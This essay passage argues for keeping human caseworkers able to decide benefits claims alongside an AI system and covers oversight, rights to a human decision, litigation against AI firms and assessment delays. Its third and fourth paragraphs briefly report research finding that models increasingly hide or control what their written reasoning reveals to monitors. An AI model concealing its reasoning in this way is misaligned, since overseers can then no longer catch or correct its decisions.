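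Having a person check a system's decisions can be worthwhile. Between 2013 and 2015 a computer system in Michigan, far simpler than today's AI, accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations the system had made without human involvement and found 93 per cent of them wrong. A caseworker who read a few dozen of those files would probably have noticed the errors.

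However, a duty of oversight can achieve almost nothing in practice. If the four remaining caseworkers in the invented office must approve all 2,000 decisions a week, each handles 500, which leaves less than five minutes per claim. They cannot read a medical history in that time, so they will mostly approve. Requiring their approval may even make matters worse, because managers can then blame a caseworker for the system's mistake.

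Reading the system's own explanation may not help much either. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. It calls an AI system monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it when it does something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads what the first one does and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. In May 2026 the institute examined how oversight might deteriorate, drawing on 25 interviews with experts for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

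AI systems had begun to get harder to monitor by December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning reveals. A clear letter explaining why a claimant lost her housing support might therefore have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

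This is a serious problem for anyone supervising an agent that works for hours on a company's computers. It is less serious for a benefits decision, because the rules are public and a caseworker can apply them to the same facts without knowing how the model works. An office can therefore still apply Winner's rule to the decision, even if the model itself may not meet it. This only works if the benefits rules stay simple enough for a person to use. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems will help write laws that people can no longer follow without AI, and a benefits code with thousands of interacting conditions would be such a law.

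### Caseworkers who still decide

Supervisors who only approve decisions could lose their skill, as the Polish doctors may have done after working with AI, and new staff may never acquire it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. The office might therefore stop training caseworkers before the system could work without them.

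A benefits office cannot try Winner's disconnection on everyone without delaying payments that some people need for rent, but it can take a small part of its work off the AI every week. Suppose it has cut its caseworkers from 50 to ten. Five of them decide 200 randomly chosen claims from start to finish without seeing the AI's answer. The other five decide claims for people who have asked for a human decision.

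The random claims keep the caseworkers in practice and test the system. If the system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of claims, that is 40 people a week, and about four of them will be in the sample. If a software update doubles the error rate, the sample will contain about 32 wrongful refusals over the next four weeks instead of 16, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so someone has to recheck every claim where the caseworker's decision differs from the system's.

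Such an office would also be better prepared if the system failed or somebody hacked it. Four caseworkers could decide 160 claims a week by hand, while ten could decide 400, enough for the most urgent fifth of claims. If the ten could no longer apply the rules without help, parliament would learn that it had made the rules too complicated.

The obvious argument against this plan is its cost. Six extra salaries are easy to see in a budget, while the benefits appear only when something goes wrong. If the reviews usually favour the AI, a finance minister will reasonably ask why the office pays people to do the same work less well. Part of the answer is that the minister also controls the AI, so its accuracy today does not show what it would do under a different minister. But the plan would be fragile unless the law set a minimum number of claims for people to decide. The random sample also finds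 only a tenth of the people whom the system wrongly refuses, so the rest have to find the office themselves.

### A right to deal with a person

Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, expect AI that translates sign language to become what Illich called a radical monopoly, which deaf people could not practically avoid. They distinguish systems that public bodies offer alongside human interpreters from those offered in place of interpreters. If the systems replace interpreters, deaf people would have to simplify their signing to suit the software, and hearing people would feel less need to learn to sign or to pay for interpreters. A tool meant to include deaf people could then isolate them, an example of what Illich called counterproductivity.

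This is a philosophical argument, and Seron and Fynes offer no measurements of what such tools have done so far. A deaf patient loses a great deal when software replaces a human interpreter, but may gain when no interpreter would have been available. A right to a human interpreter would prevent that loss without taking the software away from patients who would otherwise have nobody.

Some laws already provide rights of this kind. European data protection law gives people a right not to face important decisions made by a computer alone, though a national law can allow such decisions if it includes safeguards. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept a right to ask for human intervention. A 2024 Brussels ordinance requires public services to offer a counter, a telephone line and contact by post. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay cash in shops the same year.

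These rights protect people who cannot or will not use a digital service, and they also keep some human staff employed. But they can weaken even if nobody repeals them. Suppose a public counter costs 300,000 pounds a year to run. With 10,000 visitors a year, each visit costs 30 pounds. If all but 500 switch to the AI service because it is quicker, each visit costs 600 pounds, and closing the counter starts to look sensible. Ithaca lost its passenger railway in much the same way.

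Waiting time also matters. If the AI in the benefits office answers in a day and a person takes six weeks, someone who cannot pay this month's rent has no real choice. The person deciding the claim also needs the authority to disagree with the AI, and should look at the claim before seeing the AI's answer. A useful right would therefore include a time limit, an independent decision, and funding that does not fall when fewer people use it. With five caseworkers, the hypothetical office could offer this to one claimant in ten.

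### Asking a court to stop the companies

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their case relies on a Californian law against unfair competition. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, and that the threat has forced the groups to divert money and staff from other work. They also cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

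Illich had hoped for lawsuits like this one, which is more practical than a case against the car because it has five defendants instead of millions. An order against all five would also spare each the disadvantage of stopping first, much as a shared rule does for Amish families. This may matter because, according to Swenson, some heads of AI companies have said they support slowing down.

Frontier AI also has some of the features that made nuclear power easy to refuse. Companies train the largest models in a few enormous data centres, which a court or regulator could find. O'Neill and colleagues propose capping the energy or computing power available for AI, a less drastic limit than refusal that also relies on the data centres being few and large.

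But a California court's order would not bind developers in China, and President Donald Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of them. A judge may also think a legislature should make a decision this large. The Democrats, who have just won control of Congress, say they want to regulate AI, so the suit may have more effect by adding to the pressure on them than by succeeding in court.

Even if the lawsuit succeeded completely, the benefits office could go on using the model it had already bought. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), emphasises bioweapons and cyberattacks. A halt to new models would probably do more against these dangers than against gradual disempowerment, since today's models can already replace many caseworkers. It would mainly give governments more time to decide which tasks people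 should keep doing.

### Rules that do not wait for an assessment

Time matters because assessment is slow and AI research is speeding up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

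If companies improved their AI models at twice the earlier pace, they would make as much progress during the 16-month postponement of the European rules as they previously made in 32 months. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, they would make about 22 months' worth. A report on an AI model produced at the pace of the old Office of Technology Assessment would describe a model that most people had stopped using. But these figures concern how fast companies improve their models, and public offices usually adopt new technology much more slowly.

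Assessors also depend on the companies for evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

Another METR report shows that warnings can come late. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did little harm this time. The problem may get worse,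 since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

This is Collingridge's dilemma on a shorter timescale. It is most serious for remedies that depend on up-to-date knowledge of what AI can do, such as a lay panel's report on a particular model. Parliament can pass other rules before anyone knows how good next year's model will be. For example, it could require that people decide a tenth of all claims, create a right to a human decision, or require that caseworkers can apply the benefits code by hand. These rules also make it easier to change course later, as Collingridge advised.

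### Where AI could make an old remedy cheaper

Some of the older remedies failed partly because they took so much time and expertise. Felsenstein wanted ordinary users to be able to alter their computers, but few people learned to program. Today a caseworker can describe a small program in plain English, such as one that warns her when a claimant is about to miss a deadline, and have an AI model write it. At Lucas, the workers who wound motors could contribute little to a plan that depended on engineers, but a similar group could now get much further by themselves. They would still depend on the company that ran the model, unless their employer or union downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines.

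Citizens' panels could also become cheaper. Software already sorts thousands of votes in public consultations on AI, and models can translate and summarise evidence for a panel in any language. These tools do not give panels any more power, because a government can still ignore a panel's report, even if 15,000 people contribute to it instead of 15.

The largest gain might be in appeals. In the invented office, the system wrongly refuses 40 people a week, and many of them would give up because they cannot face the rules and forms. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with the AI on the other side. Such a delegate could read the refusal, find the mistake and draft an appeal in minutes, where claimants once needed an experienced adviser.

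A delegate has risks of its own. It may come from the same company as the office's system and make the same errors. The office could also use AI to answer the appeals, and then two systems would exchange arguments that neither the claimant nor the caseworkers had read. A right to a short hearing with a caseworker would prevent this, but if easier appeals brought in 200 more people a week and each hearing took an hour, the office would have to hire five more caseworkers.
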